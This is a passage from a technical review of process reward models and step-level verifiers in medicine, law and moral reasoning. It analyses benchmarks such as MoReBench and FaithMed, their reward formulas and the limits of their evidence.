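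Med-PRM receives a fixed set of documents before it starts. Med-TIV, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), searches for documents while it checks a solution. It writes a query about a claim in the solution, reads the results from medical abstracts and textbooks, and can search again before giving its verdict.

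Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole solution, so it is not a PRM. The researchers trained it using only the whole-solution labels from Med-PRM's dataset, deliberately leaving out the step labels. Training rewards the verifier for a correct verdict in the required format, without grading its searches or its critique.

Both verifiers then helped to choose among 32 solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B:

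| Method | MedQA | Average of four medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Med-PRM | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| Med-TIV | 75.3% | 60.4% |

Majority voting alone reached 66.4% on MedQA. Med-TIV also needed fewer solutions, reaching 72.1% with four. A separate test suggests that the searches contributed little to the improvement. Reinforcement learning without a search tool raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding the tool raised it only to 70.5%. When a medically trained model wrote the solutions, the tool again added about one point.

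So most of the gain came from training a verifier to reason before giving its verdict, which fits Lee's finding that verifiers that write critiques did better on medical exams. Search may matter more outside exams, because exam questions test established knowledge that a language model has often already learned, whereas a doctor may need the results of a recent trial or a local prescribing rule. Search would help only if the collection included these, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that theirs may lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

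*MedGuideX* (2026) turns guidelines into functions that a computer can run. Running them can check the path a model took to its answer, not just whether its reasoning sounds consistent with a retrieved passage. This brings medicine closer to formal proof, but only for decisions that a guideline spells out.

### Rewarding good use of evidence

The verifiers above judge finished solutions. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses step rewards to train the model that does the reasoning, and compares that model directly with one trained on outcomes alone.

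Their rewards follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine, a standard approach to basing clinical decisions on research:

| Stage | What the step should do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Turn the case into a clear clinical question | First step |
| Acquire | Search for relevant evidence | Any search |
| Appraise | Judge whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim | After a search returns results |
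| Apply | Fit the evidence to this patient | After a search returns results |
| Assess | Review the reasoning and the decision | Final answer |

The researchers worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria, then merged, rewrote or removed those that overlapped, rarely applied or nearly always got the same result. A medical expert reviewed the remaining 15. During training, a language model judges each step only on the criteria for its stage. The credit for step $k$ of solution $i$ is

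$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^{P}.$$

Here $A_i^{O}$ is the usual GRPO credit for the final answer. The credit for each step, $A_{i,k}^{P}$, depends on how well the step met its criteria compared with other steps taken at a similar point with similar evidence. A good search can therefore earn some credit even if the model later misreads the results.

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models and tested them on seven sets of medical questions. The table shows average accuracy.

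| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, with access to search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome rewards | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome rewards and one process score per solution | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome rewards and step scores | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Step scores improved on outcome rewards by 6.8 and 4.7 points, about 5.8 on average. The paper's introduction gives 10.8, but its tables and abstract support the lower figure. The control in the third row also uses process feedback, but it gives every step in a solution the same score, so an early search can gain or lose credit because of something that happens later. This version gained almost nothing, so the benefit seems to come from matching the feedback to the step.

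For the 4B model, just over half of the gain came from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The gain on the other six tests averaged about 2.5 points. Calculation is the part of medicine most like mathematics, so the overall average is weaker evidence of better clinical judgment than it appears. On the three tests not used in training, step scores still added 3.1 points for the 4B model and 5.7 for the 1.7B model.

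Step scores also helped less when the models first learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, adding only 1.1 points for the 1.7B model and 2.1 for the 4B model. Imitating good solutions may teach models some of the same habits as step scores.

The reasoning also improved, at least by the researchers' own criteria. The 4B model's score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2% to 53.9%, and its score for applying evidence rose from 23.3% to 41.4%. Its score for reviewing its own decision was still only 19.1% after training. But training rewarded the models for meeting these same criteria, so they may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. The accuracy figures are more convincing because they were measured against answer keys.

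One of the paper's examples shows that reasoning can follow its sources and still be wrong. A 12-year-old with leprosy has four skin patches. The untrained model chooses three drugs because leprosy is serious. The trained model chooses two because the retrieved text classifies four patches as the milder form and recommends two drugs for it. Its reasoning follows the text much more closely, but since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended the same three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the milder one. A judge that checks steps against retrieved documents will reward a model for correctly applying an outdated guideline.

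### What counts as a step in a clinical note?

The work closest to open-ended writing is the verifier in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. It judges the part of a note that lists a patient's problems and says what the doctor plans to do about them. A note like this isn't a chain of deductions, so the researchers worked with physicians to decide what a step should be:

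- The name or description of each problem is a step, because insurers and medical coders rely on the list.
- Each sentence under a problem is a step.
- After each problem comes an extra step for whether the entry is complete, and another follows the last problem for the whole list.
- A final step rates the note overall.

Theorists worried that a missing step has no text to label, and the completeness steps solve this problem. In one example, a plan for neck strain left out an MRI scan, and the verifier gave the completeness step for neck strain a score of 0.11. The researchers added these steps so that the verifier wouldn't favour short notes that avoid mistakes by leaving things out. The same idea could help in diagnosis, where a step for checking whether anything is missing would let a PRM record an overlooked allergy.

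The training notes came from synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Google's Gemini model wrote false, invented and unhelpful sentences, which the researchers swapped into good notes. They also deleted sentences or whole problems from the notes. This produced 9,680 flawed notes without anyone labeling them line by line.

On 80 conversations, the verifier picked the good note over flawed versions 98.8% of the time. Picking the note that physicians preferred from three candidates was much harder, and the verifier got 45 of the 80 right (56.2%). Gemini 1.5 Pro got 40, and guessing would get about 27. The second test is more realistic, because most model-written notes in practice won't contain a planted error.

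The researchers compared step scoring with whole-note scoring by using the same trained verifier in two ways. Multiplying all its step scores gave the 56.2%, while using only the final step's score gave 51.2%. The difference is four notes, and they had picked the version of the verifier that did best on this test with step scores, which favours step scoring. A verifier trained with only one label per note did clearly worse than either. Learning to judge the steps seems to have helped even when the verifier gave only an overall score.

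Nine physicians then took part in a blind comparison. For each conversation, a language model wrote 2,000 notes, and each version of the verifier selected one as the best. The physicians tended to prefer notes selected by versions that had done well on the two tests, and performance on the preference test seemed to matter more. The researchers note that no current method predicts physicians' preferences well. Their format for a good note came from a panel of internal medicine physicians, and the researchers expect that other specialties may need different formats and steps.

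## How well does step-level supervision work in law?

Lawyers already have conventions for dividing an argument into parts. American law students learn to state the issue, the rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. German students follow a similar order, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers.

Each part can contain several steps, some much easier to check than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, give the example of a fraud case from Hunan, China. A man named Deng took 50,000 yuan from a buyer by pretending to own some timber. He later confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. The court's reasoning comes down to seven steps:

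| Step | Part | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fraud involving a "huge" amount carries three to ten years in prison. | Rule | The text of the statute |
| 2. In Hunan, 50,000 yuan is a huge amount. | Rule | The provincial court's sentencing notice |
| 3. Deng took 50,000 yuan by pretending to own the timber. | Facts | The case file, unless the evidence conflicts |
| 4. This was fraud. | Application | A list of the offence's elements, though interpretation may decide whether the facts meet them |
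| 5. The range is therefore three to ten years. | Application | Logic alone |
| 6. The confession, repayment and forgiveness justify a low sentence. | Application | The file confirms all three, but their weight is a matter of judgment |
| 7. Deng should serve three years. | Conclusion | The court's sentence, which shows what one judge decided |

An error in a checkable step can be serious. An earlier system, PLJP, cited the right statute but missed the Hunan threshold in step 2, and recommended only one to two years. But verifying the first five steps would not show whether three years was better than four. Step 4 is also provisional, since evidence that Deng honestly believed he owned the timber would overturn it.

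### Adding step rewards to outcome rewards

Several groups have trained Chinese legal models with a reward for their reasoning as well as for the right outcome. Chen and colleagues' policy, built on Qwen3-8B, can search statutes, legal books, past judgments and sentencing guidelines. It lists the factors that should affect the sentence, and a larger model scores the list by whether the case facts support each factor. The total reward is

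$$R = 0.8\,O + 0.2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the score for the factors, between 0 and 1, and $O$ is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the correct one of ten ranges.

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Juris Policy Optimization, in which a model first learns to imitate a larger model's reasoning in four sections, on the facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct predictions, for including all four sections at sufficient length, and for consistency between them. To measure consistency, a simple statistical classifier estimates whether the cited statute usually goes with such facts, a table lists which charges go with which statutes, and a bell curve for each charge shows which sentences are typical.

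*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers compensation for dismissal, work injuries and traffic accidents. Its reward for legal procedure is the share of preset keywords that appear in the solution. For traffic accidents, the keywords relate to liability, insurance and the compensation calculation.

*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on multiple-choice law questions. A language model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 for "legal validity", based on its agreement with the reference answer, use of legal syllogisms and proper citation.

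The first three groups report a comparison that isolates the added reward:

| Experiment | Measure | Without the added reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Correct sentence range | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| Kang and colleagues | Closeness to the court's sentence, from 0 to 1 | 0.466 | 0.501 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct compensation | 50.8% | 57.4% |

The gain in sentencing is about 37 cases out of 1,698. Earlier in training, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' main result is higher, at 44.3%, but they give no outcome-only result to compare with it. They also don't explain why the model in the comparison reached only 38.4%.

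Kang and colleagues score sentence predictions using $e^{-3d}$, where $d$ is the error as a share of the true sentence. If every prediction were off by the same proportion, the improvement would mean the error fell from 25% to 23%, a reduction of about nine days on a one-year sentence. The reward also raised the F1 score for charge prediction from 0.875 to 0.908.

Cai and colleagues found that the legal-validity reward led to faster learning and higher accuracy, but they show this only as a curve and don't give a final number. Reinforcement learning with all their rewards raised average accuracy on three legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%.

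The largest gain was on calculations, as it was for *FaithMed*'s larger model in medicine. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 60.7%, by training on easy problems first and adding the keyword reward only for the hard ones.

These rewards are also a loose form of step-level supervision, because they are combined into a single score for the whole solution. In *FaithMed*, process feedback of this kind added almost nothing until each step received its own score. Kang and colleagues partly do this by weighting each section's text according to its consistency score. Together with a related change to the size of the training updates, this raised their sentencing measure from 0.501 to 0.536.

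### Rewarding the form of legal reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' keyword reward can give credit for poor reasoning. In a traffic case, the sentence "insurance is irrelevant here" could get the same credit as a correct application of the policy limit. Still, the reward improved accuracy, perhaps because the keywords act as a checklist that leads the model to consider insurance at all. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include a control with random scores, so some of the gain may have come only from breaking ties, as in Gwak and Ritter's experiment.

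The human evaluation also measured form more than soundness. Four law students rated answers to 40 traffic-accident questions for completeness, coverage of the legal elements and conciseness. The trained model averaged 4.70 out of 5, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 4.33, mainly because its answers were more concise. But on the full set of traffic-accident questions, it calculated the right compensation 47% of the time, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-R1.

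*LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "process reward" that encourages a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Kang and colleagues' structure reward is similar because it depends on whether each section exists and how long it is.

The consistency reward measures more than form, but it favours typical outcomes. Suppose sentences for an offence average 12 months, with a standard deviation of six. A prediction of 12 months gets the full score for consistency with the charge, while a prediction of 24 months gets about 0.14 ($e^{-2}$), even if the case is unusually serious. The outcome reward works against this during training, because it depends on the sentence the court gave.

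One of Kang and colleagues' examples contains an error that these checks would miss. A man pushes his neighbour, who falls and breaks a leg. The model starts from a sentence of about a year and reduces it to ten months for a surrender and confession that the case description doesn't mention. The model still gets full marks for the statute and the charge, and ten months is a plausible sentence for the offence. The court gave 12 months, so the model would have been closer without the reduction.

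Other tests suggest that the model learned more than a template. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 cases. The fully trained model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the model trained only by imitation. Three legal experts also rated the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which model had written it. They found the sentencing step satisfactory 70% of the time after full training and 47% after imitation alone.

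Neither test included a model trained with outcome rewards alone, so the improvements could have come from reinforcement learning in general. Kang and colleagues did make that comparison, using GPT-5.2 as the judge with instructions that didn't mention the four sections. GPT-5.2 rated reasoning at 3.90 out of 5 for the full method and 3.36 for outcome-only training. This is the most direct evidence that legal step rewards improve the reasoning itself, but it relies on another model's scores.

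Chen and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of three legal experts, who rated the lists of sentencing factors for 200 cases. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' combined ratings, and the experts' correlation with one another was 0.64. The gap between the judge and the experts may be larger than these figures suggest, because combined ratings are less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to match.

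### A step verifier for court decisions

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on Hong Kong court cases. Each step's label is the lowest of three scores. GPT-4, given the court's reasoning and decision, assigns two of them, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it advances the argument. The third is the share of sampled continuations that reach the court's decision, as in *Math-Shepherd*'s soft estimation.

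When the verifier flags a step, the system diagnoses the error and tries to correct it, for example by looking up a statute or recalculating damages. This raised accuracy from 74.5% to 80.3% at predicting whether the court would support the claim. With a language model that was prompted to verify steps but not trained for the task, accuracy reached 78.1% or 78.4%, depending on the method. So most of the gain came from checking and correcting the reasoning, even with a prompted verifier, and training the verifier on legal steps added about two points.

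Shi and colleagues also used verifiers to choose among ten predictions for each case. Their legal PRM reached 76.8%. General methods, including a PRM trained on general reasoning in the style of Lightman and colleagues, scored around 74% to 75%, about the same as a single prediction without a verifier. This is consistent with the weak performance of mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro's law questions, and extends the finding from exam questions to real cases. However, Shi and colleagues don't report how much of the general training data was mathematical.

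All of this depends on an answer key, which here is the court's decision to support or reject the claim. With only two possible outcomes, lucky guesses are an even bigger problem than in multiple-choice exams. The verifier flags steps that score below 0.5, but a worthless step could get about 0.5 for its continuations by chance. The method relies on GPT-4's two scores to catch such steps, and GPT-4 had seen the decision.

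Judgment prediction also leaves out much of the work of establishing facts. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 use the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the case descriptions until they contained enough information to reach the court's decision. They then checked that the descriptions didn't reveal the result. A lawyer preparing for trial has no such description and must work out which witnesses the judge will believe.

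### Legal analysis graded by lawyers

No published study appears to have tested a mathematics-trained PRM or policy on free-text legal analysis graded by lawyers, though a small one would be easy to miss. There is also no clear evidence that step rewards beat outcome rewards on such work. Nagl lists 19 evaluations of automatic graders for written legal answers, and none of the graders is a PRM.

Researchers could test step-level supervision in law with existing materials. *PLawBench* (2026) has expert rubrics that award ten points for each step of a case analysis, regardless of the final conclusion. *LexRubric* (2026) contains 4,151 expert criteria for reasoning and logic. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning* (2026), seven law-faculty experts graded LLM answers to Japanese bar exam questions, but they graded each answer as a whole. Researchers could have a mathematics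 PRM and the base model it was trained from score the same answers, then compare both sets of scores with the experts' marks.

However, lawyers' marks are a noisy standard. In one German exercise that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 exam scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. A test of a verifier would need several graders for each answer, since the verifier can't reliably match one lawyer's marks if other lawyers don't.

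Two studies in Nagl's review offer indirect evidence on whether lawyers should score an answer in parts. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law exams. Giving it the professor's rubric improved its agreement with the professor, but asking it to score each element of the rubric separately brought no further improvement. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons of whole answers correlated at 0.91 with the intended levels, while their rubric scores correlated at 0.15. The researchers had created the levels by prompting a model. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so better rubrics might produce a higher correlation. Rubric items also aren't always reasoning steps.

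A total score can also hide a fatal mistake. Karp and colleagues had a language model grade three model-written judgments using the official criteria and solution for a Polish legal exam. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examiners gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Scoring an answer by its weakest step might avoid this, but only if the verifier recognises the fatal mistake.

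German examination law raises two further problems for step labels. The first is that examiners may not mark a defensible solution wrong just because it differs from the model answer. The second is how to score defensible solutions of different lengths. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who gives a defensible "no" to A has no reason to discuss B. Marking out of ten limits that student to four points, while scaling the four points up to ten gives full marks for a shorter answer. Anyone designing a reward that adds up step scores faces the same choice. Using the lowest step score as the reward avoids the limit but favours shorter answers, because they have fewer steps that could go wrong.

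Examiners also may not penalise one error twice. If a student wrongly answers "yes" to A, the examiner must judge the discussion of B in light of that answer. *LeanPRM*'s labelling rule instead marks every sentence after the first failure as incorrect. A legal PRM would need labels that distinguish a new mistake from a sound inference based on an old one. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on either defensible alternatives or errors carried forward.

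## How well can steps of moral reasoning be judged?

A German law examiner may have to accept several defensible answers, but can still mark them against a statute and a model solution. Moral dilemmas usually have neither. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes a case in which you are leading an expedition in the Himalayas. Maya, a physiologist on your team, hopes to collect data near the summit that could help doctors treat hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. Alex, your most reliable climber, begins to show mild signs of altitude sickness. The weather is getting worse, and you must either push on or turn back.

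The usual way to label steps automatically is to count how many continuations reach the right answer. This fails here because thoughtful people could defend either option. A researcher could declare one option correct, but the labels would then reflect whether a step favors that option rather than whether it is a good step. For example, if "turn back" were declared correct, a step noting that the research could save lives would get a low label because it makes a model more likely to push on, even though ignoring that consideration would make the reasoning worse.

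A grader can still check plain facts and spot contradictions, but must also decide which considerations matter, how much weight each deserves and whether the reasoning has left any out.

### Grading considerations instead of conclusions

Chiu and colleagues tried to make some of these judgments gradable. *MoReBench* has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. In 59% of the cases the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act itself, for example as an AI system running a rescue operation. Each case has between 20 and 49 criteria, divided into five dimensions:

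| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% |
| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations bear on one another and on the conclusion | 24% |
| Helpful outcome | Making the options and their consequences clear | 16% |
| Clear process | Setting out well-supported reasoning in order | 13% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% |

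The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3, for something that ruins a response, to +3, for something essential. A second expert then revised the list. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a response meets each criterion.

The criteria apply to the whole response rather than to individual steps, so a response can meet "identifies that Alex is the strongest climber" in any sentence. But most of the criteria describe things a good chain of thought would do along the way, which makes them the closest thing ethics has to step labels.

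The printed scoring formula needs some care. For criteria with weights $p_j$, it is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j \text{sgn}(p_j)\, r_j\, p_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}, \qquad r_j \in \{-1, 1\},$$

where $r_j$ represents whether the response meets criterion $j$. Multiplying a weight by its own sign makes it positive, so on a literal reading, a response would gain points by doing something harmful. The accompanying text describes the opposite: a perfect response meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and scores 100. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe a rule that fits the text. A response earns a criterion's full weight, ignoring the sign, if it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. Its score is the share of the total weight that it earns.

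Here are three criteria from the climbing case, applied to two imaginary responses:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies that Alex is the strongest climber | +2 | No | No |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | No | Yes |

The total weight is 8. Response A earns 3 for its conclusion and 3 for not abandoning Alex, so it scores 75. Response B earns only the 3 for its conclusion, so it scores 37.5. The literal formula would give −0.25 to A and 0.5 to B, so B would score higher even though it leaves a sick climber on the mountain.

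### How far do the experts agree?

To test the judge model, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently decide whether responses to 100 cases met each criterion, which gave 7,176 pairs of verdicts. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the experts. However, they also report an F1 of 74.9 for human experts in the same test, which would normally correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5, so the true agreement may be lower than 0.75. The judge model's F1 was 77.2, so it matched an expert's verdicts about as well as another expert did.

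This is agreement about what a text contains. Two philosophers could agree that a response mentions the value of the research but disagree about whether that value justifies the risk to Alex. *MoReBench* doesn't measure how often its experts disagree about the dilemmas themselves, and its procedure hides some of that disagreement because reviewers had instructions to remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. This makes the rubrics fairer, but leaves mostly considerations that both sides can accept. A verifier trained on such criteria might learn to identify relevant considerations but not how to weigh them.

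### Can opposite conclusions score equally well?

A rubric that grades reasoning fairly should give similar scores to good arguments for opposite conclusions. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 cases. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five others wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The rubrics separated the three levels of quality. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

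This suggests that experts can write criteria for good moral reasoning without first settling the verdict, but the test could miss a large bias in individual rubrics. Suppose the climbing rubric favours turning back by 20 points, and a rubric for another case favours telling the truth by 20 points. Because the researchers assigned conclusions at random, each group of experts would argue for the favoured side in about half the cases. The biases would mostly cancel out, so the two groups' average scores would still be close. A better test would compare the two arguments within each case and check whether their scores differ more than those of two good arguments for the same conclusion.

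Some rubrics also deliberately fix the verdict. The instructions allowed experts to require a definite answer, especially when the model itself has to act or when all reasonable arguments support the same conclusion. Even the climbing rubric is not entirely neutral, since it deducts 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. A philosopher who believes that the duty to a sick companion always comes first would lose those points for saying so.

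### Do mathematics scores predict moral reasoning?

Chiu and colleagues compared the moral reasoning scores of 14 reasoning models from 2025 with their results on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam (broad academic knowledge, including science) and Chatbot Arena (users' preferences). The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216 when they graded the models' thinking traces, and from −0.115 to 0.429 when they graded final answers. They conclude that mathematics, code and science benchmarks do not predict moral reasoning.

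These ranges include scores corrected for length. A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also multiply each model's score by 1,000 and divide by its average length in characters. The correction changes the ranking dramatically:

| Model | Thinking trace | Average length | Thinking trace, corrected | Final answer, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 | 75.4 |
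| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 2,228 | 28.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 40.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scores well below Qwen3 on its thinking trace but more than twice as high as Qwen3 on its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is last in this table on its thinking trace and second on its final answer. One likely reason is that developers of closed models often publish only a summary of the thinking, which may leave out considerations the model wrote down. *MoReBench* cites Gemini's weak scores for logical process, alongside its success in mathematics and programming competitions, as a sign that logical skill may not carry over to moral questions. But a summary is poor evidence of the model's full reasoning.

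With only 14 models, the correlations are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value from about −0.36 to 0.67, and the real uncertainty is greater because several of the models come from the same developer.

More fundamentally, a weak correlation across models doesn't show that training fails to transfer. If mathematical training added five points to every model's moral reasoning score, it would raise a terse model from 45 to 50 and a wordy one from 65 to 70. If the terse model were also better at mathematics, comparing the two trained models would make mathematical skill look harmful, even though the training helped both. Real models differ in size, style and much of their training, and any of these differences could hide the effect of mathematical training. All 14 were also reasoning models, so comparing them provides little evidence of how they would have scored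 without reasoning training.

Researchers would need to grade the same model on moral dilemmas before and after mathematical training, as Huan and colleagues did for medicine and other subjects.

### Do the rubrics miss good reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underrates models because its rubrics are too narrow and open-ended answers don't show all of a model's knowledge. In June 2026 they had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the weighted content of the human rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

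The smaller models' results are a reason for caution. Mistral 7B, an old and weak model, covered 86% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar believe that even weak models know most of what matters in these cases. The other possibility is that a model can match most of an expert's list by producing many sensible-sounding criteria, without understanding the case well.

The models also raised points that the experts had missed. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a beloved band after allegations against its singer. In their rubrics, an expert wrote that another journalist might write the article anyway, and GPT-5.4 wrote that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias them. Both points are reasonable, and a response could be thoughtful without mentioning either.

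Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts' rubric. But the models usually wrote longer rubrics, and 2,559 of their extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma fairly. They acknowledge that some people wouldn't count these as moral considerations. On consequences and harms, the counts were about even, with 878 points found only by models and 917 found only by experts.

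The wording of a criterion also affects which responses pass. In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, the expert's criterion required a response to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane". A model's criterion asked whether the response considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The judge failed a response on the expert's criterion but passed it on the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, responses met the human criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's criterion 89.4% of the time. Labels for moral steps would have the same problem, because one adverb in the instructions could change whether a step is labelled good or bad.

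Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the human-written criteria against *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should apply to most good responses, not just those that follow one line of argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark. One criterion had required a response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version required it to address why the therapist's recommendation matters and why the patient is hesitating.

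The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Nearly all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. In a check on five of the models, the three larger ones went from meeting about 58% of these criteria to 96%, and their scores on the other criteria hardly changed.

This is good evidence that a low score can reflect a narrow rubric. It is weaker evidence that models reason well, because more general criteria are also easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test may no longer measure anything difficult. The case for rewriting so many criteria also depends on the judge. Three models that independently checked a sample of the human criteria unanimously judged 24% of them too narrow.

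Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's. *MoReBench* contains a rough comparison. The essays its experts intended to be high quality scored 53 to 55 out of 100, if the researchers used the same scale throughout, while the 14 models' final answers averaged 72.3. The essays covered only 30 cases and were shorter than most of the models' answers. Still, if trained philosophers score in the fifties when trying to reason well, a model's score in the sixties is not a sign of incompetence. Such scores may only mean that good writers concentrate on the considerations they think decisive.

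### Mentioning a consideration is not using it

A rubric can also give too much credit. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues point out in *Position* (August 2026) that a response can list a relevant consideration without letting it affect the argument. For example, a response could identify a risk ("Alex may be in danger") and then recommend continuing for the sake of the research, without explaining why the risk didn't matter.

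In one of *MoReBench*'s own examples, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give students fewer hints. Under one criterion, a response earns credit for considering that stunted thinking would hurt the students' tournament results. The judge gave GPT-5-mini credit for this. The model's trace includes coaches' worries about critical thinking and the fact that a championship is two weeks away, but no explicit statement that the students would play worse.

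Kierans and colleagues also object to the length correction, because it encourages models to satisfy the rubric while revealing little of their reasoning. The arithmetic supports this objection. A response of 3,000 characters that earns 60 points has a corrected score of 20, while one of 750 characters that earns 30 points scores 40, twice as much for half the credited reasoning. This incentive would be particularly bad for a PRM that scores written steps.

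Their proposals include grading deliberation separately from the decision, and testing whether the principles a model cites contribute to its conclusion. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues ran a test of the second kind. They replaced three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, and the models changed their answers 81% to 92% of the time. When the inserted argument supported the model's original choice, only 1% to 10% of answers changed.

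The text in the thinking trace can strongly affect a model's moral choices, which is encouraging for step-level supervision. But each inserted argument was written to support a conclusion, and a model could have followed that conclusion without using the reasons. Researchers could test this by removing one consideration at a time, such as Alex's confusion, and checking whether the model becomes more willing to continue.

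### Judging steps by a moral theory

If experts disagree because they hold different moral theories, a grader could specify the theory first. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone's welfare, while Kantian ethics forbids treating people merely as means. The step "the research could save thousands, so we may risk Alex's life" might follow from utilitarianism but violate Kantian ethics. Kierans and colleagues define the task as producing a judgment and a justification that follows validly from a theory's principles, given the morally relevant facts. Each step would then have something like a true label again, but only relative to the chosen theory.

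*MoReBench* has a separate set of 150 cases with rubrics for five theories. The models' thinking traces scored highest on Kantian ethics (65.9) and utilitarianism (64.8), and lowest on Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to apply a chosen framework to unfamiliar cases. Kierans and colleagues note that researchers lack a shared dataset of what each theory requires in particular situations, so each benchmark needs its own version.

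Good moral reasoning may also draw on several theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked three models to reason about everyday moral situations in four steps. A language model then divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of the reasoning chains kept the same leading theory throughout. Many of these changes may be trivial, though, because the leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each theory 20.

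Huang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with six models. Models that reasoned step by step agreed with the benchmarks' answers 60.8% of the time when they could choose their theories and 53.4% when they had to use only one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, some of which may suit everyday questions badly. Still, the difference suggests that a PRM that penalised every change of theory would discourage some useful reasoning.

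The study also gives reason to be cautious about automatic judges. A language model scored whether each change of theory was justified, and chains without a change automatically got the maximum of 1. The chains from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged only 0.191. Since 17.7% of them had no change, the rest must have averaged about 0.02. Human annotators, by contrast, considered changes of theory logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. Step labels from these two sources would be almost opposite, possibly because the annotators asked whether a change made sense while the judge looked for an explicit reason in the text.

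### Testing a verifier on moral arguments

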